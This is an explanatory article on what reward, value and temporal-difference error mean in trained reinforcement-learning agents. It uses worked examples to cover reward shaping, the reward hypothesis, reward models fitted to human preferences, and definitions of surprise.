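# What reward signals in trained reinforcement learning agents represent: value, preference or surprise

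## What are reward, value and prediction error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number called reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, and to adjust large language models after they have learned from text. Most methods also compute value, which is a forecast of future reward, and prediction error, which is the error in that forecast. Trained networks often contain internal activity that resembles one of these numbers, and researchers commonly describe what that activity represents as value, preference or surprise. *Value* means how good the agent's prospects are, *preference* means what it would choose, and *surprise* means how far events departed from expectation. The three are easy to confuse because in many situations they rise and fall together.

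### The agent and its environment

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides the world into an agent, which learns and chooses, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. For a chess program, the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. For a robot in a maze, the reward is often −1 per step, so a faster escape gives a higher total reward.

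Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even parts of the same machine, such as a robot's motors. The environment also includes whatever computes the reward, so an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed but still be unable to set it.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

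What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ = 1 a distant reward counts as much as an immediate one. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, and all the learning rules below use this recursive relation.

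The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. It can be lower or higher than the immediate reward. Sutton and Barto give the example of a small grid on which an agent moves at random and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 but sends the agent to a spot beside the edge, and with γ = 0.9 the value of the first square is only 8.8. Another square gives a reward of 5 and sends the agent to a spot away from the edge, and the value of that square is 5.3. These values depend on the policy, and would be different for an agent that never bumped into the edge.

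Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) describes the advantage as the worth of an action relative to the others available.

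The agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it has to estimate values from experience. The part of the agent that makes these estimates is called the critic.

### Learning from the error in a forecast

A critic could wait until an episode ends, add up the rewards, and compare the total with its original estimate. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After each step it compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, made up of the reward that has just arrived and the estimate for the new state. The gap is the TD error:

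δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The critic then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way, where α is the step size:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, illustrates the error with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a journey of 30 minutes. Five minutes later, the driver reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and expects to need 35 more minutes. The error in the first forecast is 5 + 35 − 30 = +10 minutes. The highway is faster than expected (−5), a slow truck delays the driver on the next road (+5), the last stretch takes slightly longer than expected (+3), and the final three minutes go as forecast (0). The errors sum to 13, the actual 43 minutes minus the predicted 30. In general, if the estimates stay fixed during an episode, its TD errors, suitably discounted, add up to the return minus the first estimate.

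The predicted quantity in this example is minutes on the road, so a positive error is bad news for the driver. A positive TD error means "more than forecast", and whether more is better depends on what was being forecast.

Sutton published the first formal results on temporal-difference (TD) methods in 1988. The word "surprise" comes from older work on animal conditioning. Subramanian and colleagues trace TD learning back to the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which an animal learns only when it is surprised. The connection became famous when later research found that the firing of dopamine neurons resembles a TD error.

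### Two cues

In this example, an agent waits in a start state until cue A or cue B appears, each with probability 0.5, and then receives a reward. The reward after A is always 4. The reward after B is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Every estimate starts at 0, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Here are five episodes worked by hand.

| Episode | Cue | Payment | TD error at the cue | New V(start) | TD error at the payment | New value of the cue |
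|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 0 | 0 | +4 | V(A) = 2 |
| 2 | A | 4 | +2 | 1 | +2 | V(A) = 3 |
| 3 | B | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | V(B) = 0 |
| 4 | B | 10 | −0.5 | 0.25 | +10 | V(B) = 5 |
| 5 | A | 4 | +2.75 | 1.625 | +1 | V(A) = 3.5 |

In the first episode, the payment changes only V(A). V(start) begins to change in the second, when cue A appears and already has some value. The effect of a payment therefore moves back one state per episode. In the fourth episode, one lucky payment raises V(B) above V(A), which shows the weakness of a large step size. The textbook chapter *Temporal Differences* explains that a step size of 1/k on the k-th observation keeps an exact running average, whereas with a constant step size the estimate never settles if the payments vary, though it can adapt when the environment changes.

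With shrinking steps and enough episodes the estimates reach their true values. V(A) is 4, V(B) is one tenth of 10, or 1, and V(start) is the average of the two, 2.5. The errors then look like this:

| Event | Reward + new value − old value | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Cue A appears | 0 + 4 − 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Cue B appears | 0 + 1 − 2.5 | −1.5 |
| A pays 4 | 4 + 0 − 4 | 0 |
| B pays 10 | 10 + 0 − 1 | +9 |
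| B pays nothing | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |
| A's payment fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 4 | −4 |

Most of the errors are not zero even after learning is complete, but they average to zero. At B, one error of +9 balances nine of −1. The agent has never experienced the outcome in the last row, because A has always been followed by a reward. An experimenter would have to withhold the reward to produce it.

Now suppose that the agent can choose between the cues. It chooses A, which has a value of 4, over B, which has a value of 1. But the largest prediction error in the table, +9, belongs to B, so anyone who treated the size of the error as a sign of preference would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers B.

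When value estimates are stored in a table, an error of δ moves the estimate by exactly αδ, so "target minus prediction" and "change in the prediction" are equivalent up to the factor α. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, show that this equivalence fails in neural networks. Even when the estimate is just a weighted sum of input features, it moves by αδ times the squared length of the feature vector, and in deeper networks no simple formula links the two quantities. In their experiments on a pendulum task and the Atari game Breakout, the gap between them grew with larger, more nonlinear networks and shrank as learning settled. "TD error" usually means target minus prediction, as in the formula for δ above, so recording how much a network's estimate has shifted does not measure the TD error in this sense.

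### How reward changes a policy

Some agents compute a value estimate, Q, for each action and take the action with the highest Q, so every decision uses these estimates. Policy-gradient methods, which are used in much of the training of language models, adjust the policy directly and use value estimates, if at all, only to help adjust it.

In the simplest case, the agent has one adjustable score per action, and actions with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. Sutton and Barto call these scores "preferences", but warn that "the preference has no interpretation in terms of reward". Adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change the agent's behaviour. After each action, the training procedure compares the reward with a baseline, typically an average. If the reward is higher, the chosen action's score goes up and the others go down. If it is lower, the scores move the other way. How much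 the scores change depends on the size of the difference.

In the version of the example where the agent chooses, it starts with a 50% probability of picking each option, a baseline of 2.5 and a step size of 0.1. If it tries A, the reward is 1.5 above the baseline, and the probability of A rises to about 54%. If it tries B and gets nothing, the reward is 2.5 below the baseline, and the probability of B falls to about 44%. If it tries B and gets 10, the reward is 7.5 above the baseline, and the probability of B rises to about 68%. The largest single update therefore raises the probability of the worse option, but it happens rarely. Over many tries from the 50% starting point, the difference from the baseline averages +1.5 for A and −1.5 for B, which are their advantages under a fifty-fifty policy, so the agent comes to choose A. Once it always does, V(start) has risen from 2.5 to 4, the advantage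 of A is 0 and that of B is −3, although the rewards for each option haven't changed.

For a neural network the step has the same shape:

change in weights = α × (G − baseline) × ∇ ln π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction of change in the weights that most increases the probability of the action just taken. The return minus the baseline determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. Subtracting a baseline makes the steps vary less without changing their average. In an actor–critic method, a TD error replaces G − baseline; the policy is the actor, and the critic supplies the estimates. Sutton and Barto call whatever number drives learning in this way the reinforcement signal, which is often different from the reward.

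The network takes in the state and outputs probabilities, and the agent acts. The reward comes after the action, and the training procedure turns it into a multiplier and uses that to change the weights. In standard training, reward is therefore not an input to the network. Two copies with the same weights and the same input produce the same probabilities, whatever reward follows. When textbooks write that the agent "receives" a reward, "the agent" includes the learning procedure as well as the network.

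Some agents do receive information about reward as input. A designer can include the last reward in the next state, and a game screen may display a score, but the update doesn't require either. A policy-gradient agent also doesn't need its critic to act, so developers can discard the critic after training. The remaining network has only had rewards applied to it from outside. It may still have developed an internal estimate of its prospects, because such an estimate helps it choose well, and it may or may not have come to pursue reward as such, but the update rule doesn't determine either outcome.

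### Three readings of one signal

If a researcher finds a pattern of activity in a trained agent that is stronger at cue A than at cue B, what might the pattern represent?

A signal that represents value should be 2.5 in the start state, change to 4 at A or 1 at B, and return to zero after any reward, because no more reward is coming. It would therefore fall from 1 to 0 when B gives a reward of 10. It also should not depend on how expected a state was. If A appeared every time, V(A) would still be 4, although the TD error at the cue would fall to zero.

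If the activity represents preference, it should be higher for whichever cue the agent would choose, however slight the preference. In this agent the choices follow the values, so activity should be higher for A than for B whether it represents value or preference. We can separate the two by freezing the policy, so that the agent keeps choosing A, and rewarding B nine times in ten while the critic continues to learn. V(B) then rises to 9. Activity that represents value should now be stronger at B, while activity that represents preference should still be stronger at A.

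The term "surprise" is ambiguous unless we specify what the surprise is about. Signed surprise about reward is the TD error itself, which is +1.5 at A, −1.5 at B and +9 when B pays. Unsigned surprise about reward is the size of that error, so it is equal at the two cues. That alone would rule it out as an explanation of the researcher's signal. Surprise about what the agent observed depends on how improbable the event was, regardless of what it was worth. This surprise is also equal at the two cues, but the payment outcomes rank differently. A's missing payment, which has never happened before, should produce a stronger response than B's win, which happens one time in ten.

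A recording made only at the cues cannot distinguish between value, preference and signed surprise, because all three are higher at A. This overlap is typical. Sutton and Barto describe the same problem in brain recordings, where signals related to reward correlate so strongly that experiments need careful design to tell them apart.

### What it takes to represent something

Activity inside a network *represents* a quantity when it meets three conditions. The activity tracks the quantity across situations. It changes when the quantity changes, even if the variables that usually change with the quantity stay the same. It also affects behaviour in the direction that the quantity should.

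Researchers usually test for tracking with a probe, a small model trained to predict the quantity from the activity. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call tracking "sensitivity" and measure it as the share of the uncertainty about a feature that the activity removes, from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is a weak test on its own. If cue A is blue and cue B is red, activity that reliably differs between them scores 1 for colour as well as for value.

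In a similar example from Pohl and colleagues, the red apples in an experiment are ripe and the green ones are not, so a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. They suggest using a variety that can be green when ripe. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) applies the same rule to vision. Lowering an image's contrast makes a viewer less certain of a line's angle, but a response to the uncertainty itself should persist when contrast stays fixed. With the cues, the experimenter would swap the rewards and keep the colours the same. However, a network whose weights no longer change can respond to the swap only if its input reveals the new rewards.

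A further test is whether the activity affects behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that standard probing tests only whether information is present, and that showing the network uses it requires intervening on the activity. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no part in producing the output. The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes the activity to see what gets worse, but a drop in performance shows only that the activity mattered somehow. A more specific test would copy the activity recorded at cue A into the network while the agent is looking at cue B. If that activity represents value, the agent should now accept B more often.

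*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this sort of induced mistake a separate requirement, alongside information and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues instead that criteria for identifying representations need not include misrepresentation. This dispute is about definitions, and the copying test is a useful experiment either way because, unlike ablation, it checks the direction of the effect.

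The conditions can be met to different degrees, so activity may represent value well or poorly. Activity may also meet them in one task but not another. *Representation in large language models* makes this point about the criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. For example, activity that guides an agent's choice of moves may do nothing when the same network performs a different task.

Preference is hard to fit into Pohl and colleagues' framework, which covers only representations of how the world is, was or will be and leaves goals aside. What an agent would choose is a fact about the agent, and a researcher can establish it only by offering alternatives and recording which one the agent takes. This makes it especially easy to mistake activity that only registers a decision the network has already made for a representation of preference. Such activity would track preference perfectly and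 change whenever the preference changed, but removing it would not alter any choice.

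## Does the size of a reward measure a preference?

An agent that always picks cue A over cue B prefers A, but we can infer little about its rewards from that. They could average 4 for A and 1 for B, or −16 and −19, or 400 and 100. A reward's size is relevant to preference only when compared with the other rewards in the same task, and very different sets of rewards can make the same behaviour best.

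### Subtracting the same amount from every reward

Suppose a task never ends and γ = 0.9. An agent commits to either machine X, which gives a reward of 5 at every step, or machine Y, which gives 3. A steady reward of r is worth r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r, so X has a value of 50 and Y a value of 30. If the designer subtracts 20 from every reward, the agent gets −15 per step at X and −17 at Y. The values become −150 and −170, so X is still better by 20.

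The same happens in any task that never ends. The agent loses 20 at each step whatever it does, so every value falls by 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200. Every Q falls by 200 too, which leaves the ranking of actions and all the advantages as they were. The TD errors of a critic that has finished learning also stay the same:

δ′ = (r − 20) + 0.9(V(s′) − 200) − (V(s) − 200)

= r + 0.9V(s′) − V(s) − 20 − 180 + 200 = δ

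This holds only after the critic has adjusted. If the designer makes the change during training, the old estimates are 200 too high, and the next TD error is 20 lower than it would have been. Lower errors then bring the estimates down until an agent with rewards of −15 has the same TD errors as an agent with rewards of 5.

### Scaling and shaping

Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every value, advantage and TD error by the same number. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this leaves the ranking of actions unchanged however the environment behaves. Because TD errors depend on the scale of the rewards, an error of +9 in one agent is not comparable with an error of +9 in another. In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik observes that rewards of 1,000, 999 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 1, 0.999 and 0. He concludes that there is no objective way to compare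 utility between agents.

Another kind of change comes from the practice of giving an agent hints. A designer might add a bonus for reaching a useful place, but a careless bonus can lead the agent to circle through that place forever. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of bonus that avoids this problem, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to each reward:

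r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent in effect collects a state's potential on arrival and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run the potentials in between cancel out, which leaves −Φ of the starting state, the same amount for every policy. The value of each state therefore falls by its own potential, V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), and the TD error comes out unchanged:

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = δ

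Within a state, every action's Q falls by the same Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change either. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that single steps around a loop can still carry positive bonuses, and that only their discounted sum leaves nothing to gain from looping. The converse of the theorem is that if a bonus depends only on the transition and has to preserve the best policies in every environment, it must take this form, apart from rescaling and shifting the rewards.

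In the two-cue example, where γ = 1, suppose cue A has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. The agent now gets +10 when it reaches A, then −6 instead of the original reward of 4. The total is still 4, and choosing A is still the agent's best option. Someone who looked only at the −6 would conclude that A was a punishment.

Subtracting 20 from every reward is a case of shaping. If every state has a potential of 200 and γ = 0.9, the added term is 0.9 × 200 − 200 = −20 at each step.

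A designer could also set the potential of each state equal to its value. The shaped reward is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the TD error. In the two-cue example, a win at B then earns a reward of 9 instead of 10, and every value becomes zero. One agent's converged TD errors can therefore serve as another agent's rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Whether a number is a reward or a prediction error depends on how the training procedure uses it, and cannot be determined from the numbers alone.

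### When size and sign do matter

These results concern the best behaviour, and they assume that the agent can't avoid the change to its rewards. An agent that can end an episode early may be able to. Suppose staying gives +1 per step and leaving gives nothing from then on. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0, so the agent stays. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward in the episode, staying gives −1 per step and is worth −10. Leaving is still worth 0, because there are no later rewards to subtract from, so the agent leaves at once.

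*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the general condition that the potential must be zero in every state where an episode ends. Subtracting 2 per step amounts to a potential of 20 everywhere, so the designer would also have to subtract 20 when the agent leaves. Staying would then be worth −10 and leaving −20, and the agent would stay as before. Without that extra subtraction, the sign of a per-step reward affects what the agent does, as it does for the robot in the maze.

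Clipping is another exception. Some training procedures replace every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. Suppose cue B gives 10 half the time, for an average of 5, while A still gives 4. B is the better choice before clipping, but afterwards A gives 1 and B averages 0.5, so A is better. Rescaling also matters with clipping, since rewards of 0.1 and 0.5 remain distinct but rewards of 1 and 5 both become 1.

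Scale can also affect how much an agent explores. Many agents choose action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where β is a fixed number. With Q-values of 4 and 1 and β = 1, the agent picks the better action about 95% of the time. Dividing all the rewards by ten lowers this to about 57%. A constant shift has no effect on these probabilities, but it can matter to an agent that begins with estimates of zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate. With rewards of 5 and 3, such an agent might try Y first, which raises Y's estimate above zero, and never try X. With rewards of −15 and −17, the estimate for whichever machine it tries first falls below zero, so it then tries the other.

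Shaping similarly doesn't change which policy is best, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that it can speed up or slow down learning. Training often stops before an agent reaches the best policy, so two sets of rewards that are equivalent in theory can still produce different agents.

### Where is the zero point?

A negative reward isn't necessarily a punishment if shifting all the rewards leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) discusses an agent that learns to balance a pole, with a reward of 0 while the pole stays up and −1 when it falls. If the agent always runs for T steps, adding a constant c to each reward raises every possible total by Tc. A large enough c makes all the rewards positive without changing which actions are best.

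Tomasik quotes lecture notes by Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, about a robot whose behaviour stays the same when its rewards are shifted upwards. When injured, the robot would "still behave as if suffering, yelling for help, etc.", so the shift would not seem to have removed its pain. This doesn't establish that the robot is in pain, and Schubert's *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* argues that human-like interaction is not enough to show that a machine is conscious. But if a robot did feel pain, the negative sign of its rewards would be a poor explanation of it.

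One reply Tomasik considers is that an experience is negative if the agent would rather have nothing at all. An agent that could end its own run would do so early if its rewards were negative and continue as long as possible if they were positive. Tomasik doubts that the difference between negative and positive should depend so heavily on whether a lifetime is fixed, since people who knew exactly when they would die would still feel pain and pleasure as different. The test can also fail because the agent learns nothing after its run ends, so its estimate of the end state's value stays where the designer first set it. If the designer set it at −500, an agent facing −15 per step, worth −150 in total, would continue even though its rewards were negative.

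Tomasik finds it more plausible that negative experiences are those that an agent tries to avoid. He borrows an example from Schubert: if designers rewarded a robot for repairing injuries, it would injure itself to make repairs. This is a good reason to make injury lower the reward by at least as much as repair raises it, but adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the difference between being healthy and being injured. He concedes that the line between seeking and avoiding is often unclear, since the pole-balancer could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

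Another reply, from neuroscience, is that brains could have a natural zero point. Tomasik cites evidence that animals have separate systems for approach and avoidance, involving dopamine and serotonin respectively. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so one type of neuron has little room to signal a large negative error, and a second system may signal it instead. This reply doesn't apply to standard artificial agents, whose TD error is a single number that can be as negative as necessary. The zero of the TD error does stay the same when a constant is added to every reward, and some researchers have defined happiness in terms of it. In the earlier essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik isn't much troubled by the problem, because he regards happiness as a collection of responses to beneficial things, not as the sign of one number.

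### When preferences can be turned into rewards

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* starts from goals rather than rewards. It holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when this is true. It considers someone who ranks possible histories (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries over those histories. The ranking has to satisfy five axioms.

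| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
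| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount that depends only on that event. |

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee that some numerical utility matches the person's ranking. One could then define the reward for each event as the utility it adds, but that amount might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom allows a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the most recent observation and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward and a discount can reproduce a person's preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

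The reward in this theorem is unique except for its scale. It can't be shifted freely, because the ranking covers histories of different lengths, including an empty history with a utility of zero. The preferences therefore fix a zero point, and an event has a positive reward exactly when the person would rather have that event than have nothing happen. But Bowling and colleagues compare policies by the histories they produce after the same number of steps, so an agent's choices in a task that never ends don't involve the comparison with nothing and may not reveal the zero point.

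The preferences can be those of the agent's designer. The reward then encodes what the designer wants, and the theorem doesn't imply that the trained network wants it too.

Some reasonable goals break the axioms. Suppose a delivery firm wants to maximize profit while keeping its average accident rate at or below 1%. Route X earns 10 with a 2% accident rate, and route Y earns 6 with no accidents, so the firm must choose Y. Now suppose the firm tosses a coin each day to decide whether to drive its chosen route or stay at home. X then has an average accident rate of exactly 1% and earns 5 on average, while Y earns 3. The firm now prefers X, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints of this type can also violate continuity.

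In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no Markov reward can express. In the simplest, an agent moves between two states with two actions in each, and the designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states, and no others. Suppose a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. One takes action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right, and the other does the reverse, so both actions must be optimal in each state. But then the policies that take the same action in both states are also optimal, and the designer wanted to rule those out. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

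Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express. The proportion that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give a method that constructs a suitable reward whenever one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that these counterexamples don't fully establish which tasks are expressible, and extends the analysis to tasks that involve several objectives or risk aversion.

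Many of the failures disappear if the state contains more information. A reward can express "always move in the same direction" if the state includes the direction of the previous move. What a reward can express therefore depends on how someone has divided the world into states. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that in humans this division itself carries values. Her example is a woman who has given up Jewish religious law but still plans her lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. In Aronowitz's view, the values the woman no longer endorses survive in the way she divides her options.

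### Working backwards from behaviour

A researcher who observes only an agent's choices has to infer the reward from them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculated how much of the reward different kinds of data could reveal if the data were unlimited.

We can infer little about an agent's reward from an optimal policy, because the policy is compatible with every reward that makes the same actions best, including many that are not shifted, scaled or shaped versions of the original. We can infer more if the agent chooses actions with probabilities based on their advantages, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much worse the other actions are. Even then, we cannot detect potential-based shaping or changes that move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping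 the average the same.

The second ambiguity can cause problems when the environment changes. At cue B, a reward of 10 for a win that happens one time in ten has the same average as a reward of 1 for either outcome, so we can't tell the two apart from the agent's choices. But if wins become nine times as frequent, B is worth 9 under the first reward and still only 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones, a reward inferred from such data could be almost anything.

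Comparisons between sequences of behaviour are more informative. Suppose a person compares every possible pair of sequences and is more likely to pick the worse one when their returns are close. The choice frequencies then determine the exact reward of every possible step. They also determine the reward's zero point, because the comparisons include a single step against no steps at all. A person who never made mistakes would reveal less, since their choices would show only which sequence is better, not by how much. Both results assume that the researcher knows the exact form of the person's errors, and real people's errors may not take that form.

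### Rewards fitted to human choices

Developers of language models use comparisons of this sort in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can answer users' questions. They then collect people's choices between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

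The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability that people will choose the first answer:

P(first chosen) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Scores of 3 and 1 give the first answer an 88% chance of being chosen, and so do scores of 103 and 101, because only the difference counts. If people compare only answers to the same prompt, the data can't fix a common zero point across prompts, so two answers to different prompts may both score 3 without being equally good.

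Here, a larger gap between two scores means more consistent choices. Scores of 6 and 2, for example, give a probability of 98%. But consistent choices don't necessarily reflect strong feelings. A probability of 88% could mean that each person wavers between the answers, or that 88% of people firmly prefer one and the rest firmly prefer the other.

Scale matters again when developers train the language model on these scores. They often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so doubling every score without changing the penalty is equivalent to halving the penalty. Some methods avoid this by standardising the scores. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization scores several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation.

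A fitted score may also not be a reward. When researchers fit rewards to people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour, they usually assume that people add up the reward in each clip. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if people instead judge by regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

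Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step, with no discounting. In one clip it takes three steps towards the exit, and in another it takes two steps towards the exit and one step back. Both clips total −3, so people who added up rewards would be indifferent. Most people would probably prefer the first clip, in which the agent makes no mistakes. The step back takes one move and requires another to undo it, so its advantage under the best policy is −2, while every step towards the exit has an advantage of 0.

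If people do choose in this way, the standard fitting procedure gives each step its advantage under the best policy, which researchers then treat as a reward. Knox and colleagues wanted to explain why the standard assumption works so well in practice although it describes human preferences poorly. Much of the explanation is that the advantage is the average TD error under the best policy's values. Using it as a reward is therefore equivalent, on average, to shaping with those values as the potential, which doesn't change the best behaviour. For a language model that receives one score per complete answer, the two interpretations differ only by a constant for each prompt, so people's choices between answers to the same prompt can't show which is right.

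The fitted scores and the original reward can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose the shortest way out of the maze leads through a door, and someone locks it after the scores have been fitted. Walking into the door still scores 0, the highest possible score, and every detour starts with a step that scores less. An agent trained on the old scores would do best to walk into the locked door forever, while one trained on the original reward would lose a point at every step and so would do best to find another way out.

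## Does temporal-difference error measure surprise?

The TD error is signed surprise about reward. An outcome can differ from the forecast because the agent chose an action better or worse than its usual one, because of chance, or because the forecast was wrong from the start. Each of these causes adds a term to the error, and the terms can cancel.

### Advantage, luck and critic error

Suppose first that the critic's values are exact. Adding and subtracting Q(s,a) splits the TD error in two:

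δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

= [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + [r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the action. The second is luck, the difference between what followed the action this time and what follows it on average. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive a split of this kind and call the advantage "skill". In their example, two people each pick lottery numbers and one wins a million dollars. Neither choice of numbers was better, so the advantage is zero and the winner's error is all luck. In an environment without chance, the second bracket is always zero, so the TD error equals the advantage.

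A real critic's estimate is V(s) + e(s), where e(s) is its mistake about state s. Substituting this into the formula adds a third term:

δ = advantage + luck + [γe(s′) − e(s)]

The table applies this to the two cues, in the version where the agent chooses each with equal probability. The untrained critic's estimates are all zero.

| Critic | Event | TD error | Advantage | Luck | Critic's mistakes |
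|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Agent chooses B | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | B pays 10 | +9 | 0 | +9 | 0 |
| Exact | B pays nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Untrained | A pays 4 | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Untrained | B pays 10 | +10 | 0 | +9 | +1 |
| Untrained | Agent chooses B | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

In the last row the agent makes the worse choice and the critic is wrong about both states, but the TD error is zero. The −1.5 in the first row is due to luck if the environment picks the cue at random, as in the original version of the example, because the agent then has no choice to make.

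Over a whole episode with an exact critic, the return equals the starting value plus the discounted sum of the advantages and luck. An agent that chooses B and wins gets 2.5 − 1.5 + 9 = 10. This explains why the largest update in the earlier policy-gradient example favoured the worse option. The return minus the baseline was 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, made up of an advantage of −1.5 and luck of +9. An actor–critic method with an exact critic would have used only the TD error at the moment of choice, −1.5, and made B less likely.

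Advantages average to zero over the policy's actions, and luck does so over the possible outcomes, so the average TD error in a state depends only on the critic's mistakes. This is why repeated updates can correct those mistakes. A single TD error is not enough to identify which term produced it.

### Size, sign and probability

Even when temporal-difference error comes only from chance, events can rank differently by the error's sign, by its size and by how improbable the observation was. The usual measure of improbability is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent assigned to what it then observed. The result of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a one-in-a-thousand probability has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

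| Event | Signed error | Size of error | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pays 10 | +9 | 9 | 3.3 bits |
| Agent loses a coin toss for +100 or −100 | −100 | 100 | 1 bit |
| Agent draws the seven of clubs from a full deck, and every card pays the same | 0 | 0 | 5.7 bits |
| A payment of 4 arrives that the agent's model of the world predicted with certainty but its critic had valued at 0 | +4 | 4 | 0 bits |

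The card is the least likely event in the table, but it has no bearing on reward. The lost coin toss has the largest error, although half of all tosses end that way. For any single event, the signed and unsigned errors have the same magnitude, but the two measures rank events differently. The lost toss ranks last by signed error and first by unsigned error. Their averages also differ, since the tosses have a mean signed error of 0 and a mean unsigned error of 100.

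*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions of surprise from research on the brain and behaviour. Some, such as the absolute error, compare the observation with a single best guess and ignore how confident the agent was in that guess. Surprisal uses the probability the agent had assigned to the observation. Others measure how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs. In the paper's example, a person who expects a warm morning opens the curtains and sees fresh snow. The person may feel surprised because the expectation was wrong, or because the weather forecast now deserves less trust.

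These two kinds of surprise differ at cue B. After thousands of trials, a reward there still produces an error of +9 and has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, but it barely changes an agent's belief that B yields a reward one time in ten. If A yielded no reward for the first time, the error would be only −4, but the agent would have good reason to revise its beliefs about A.

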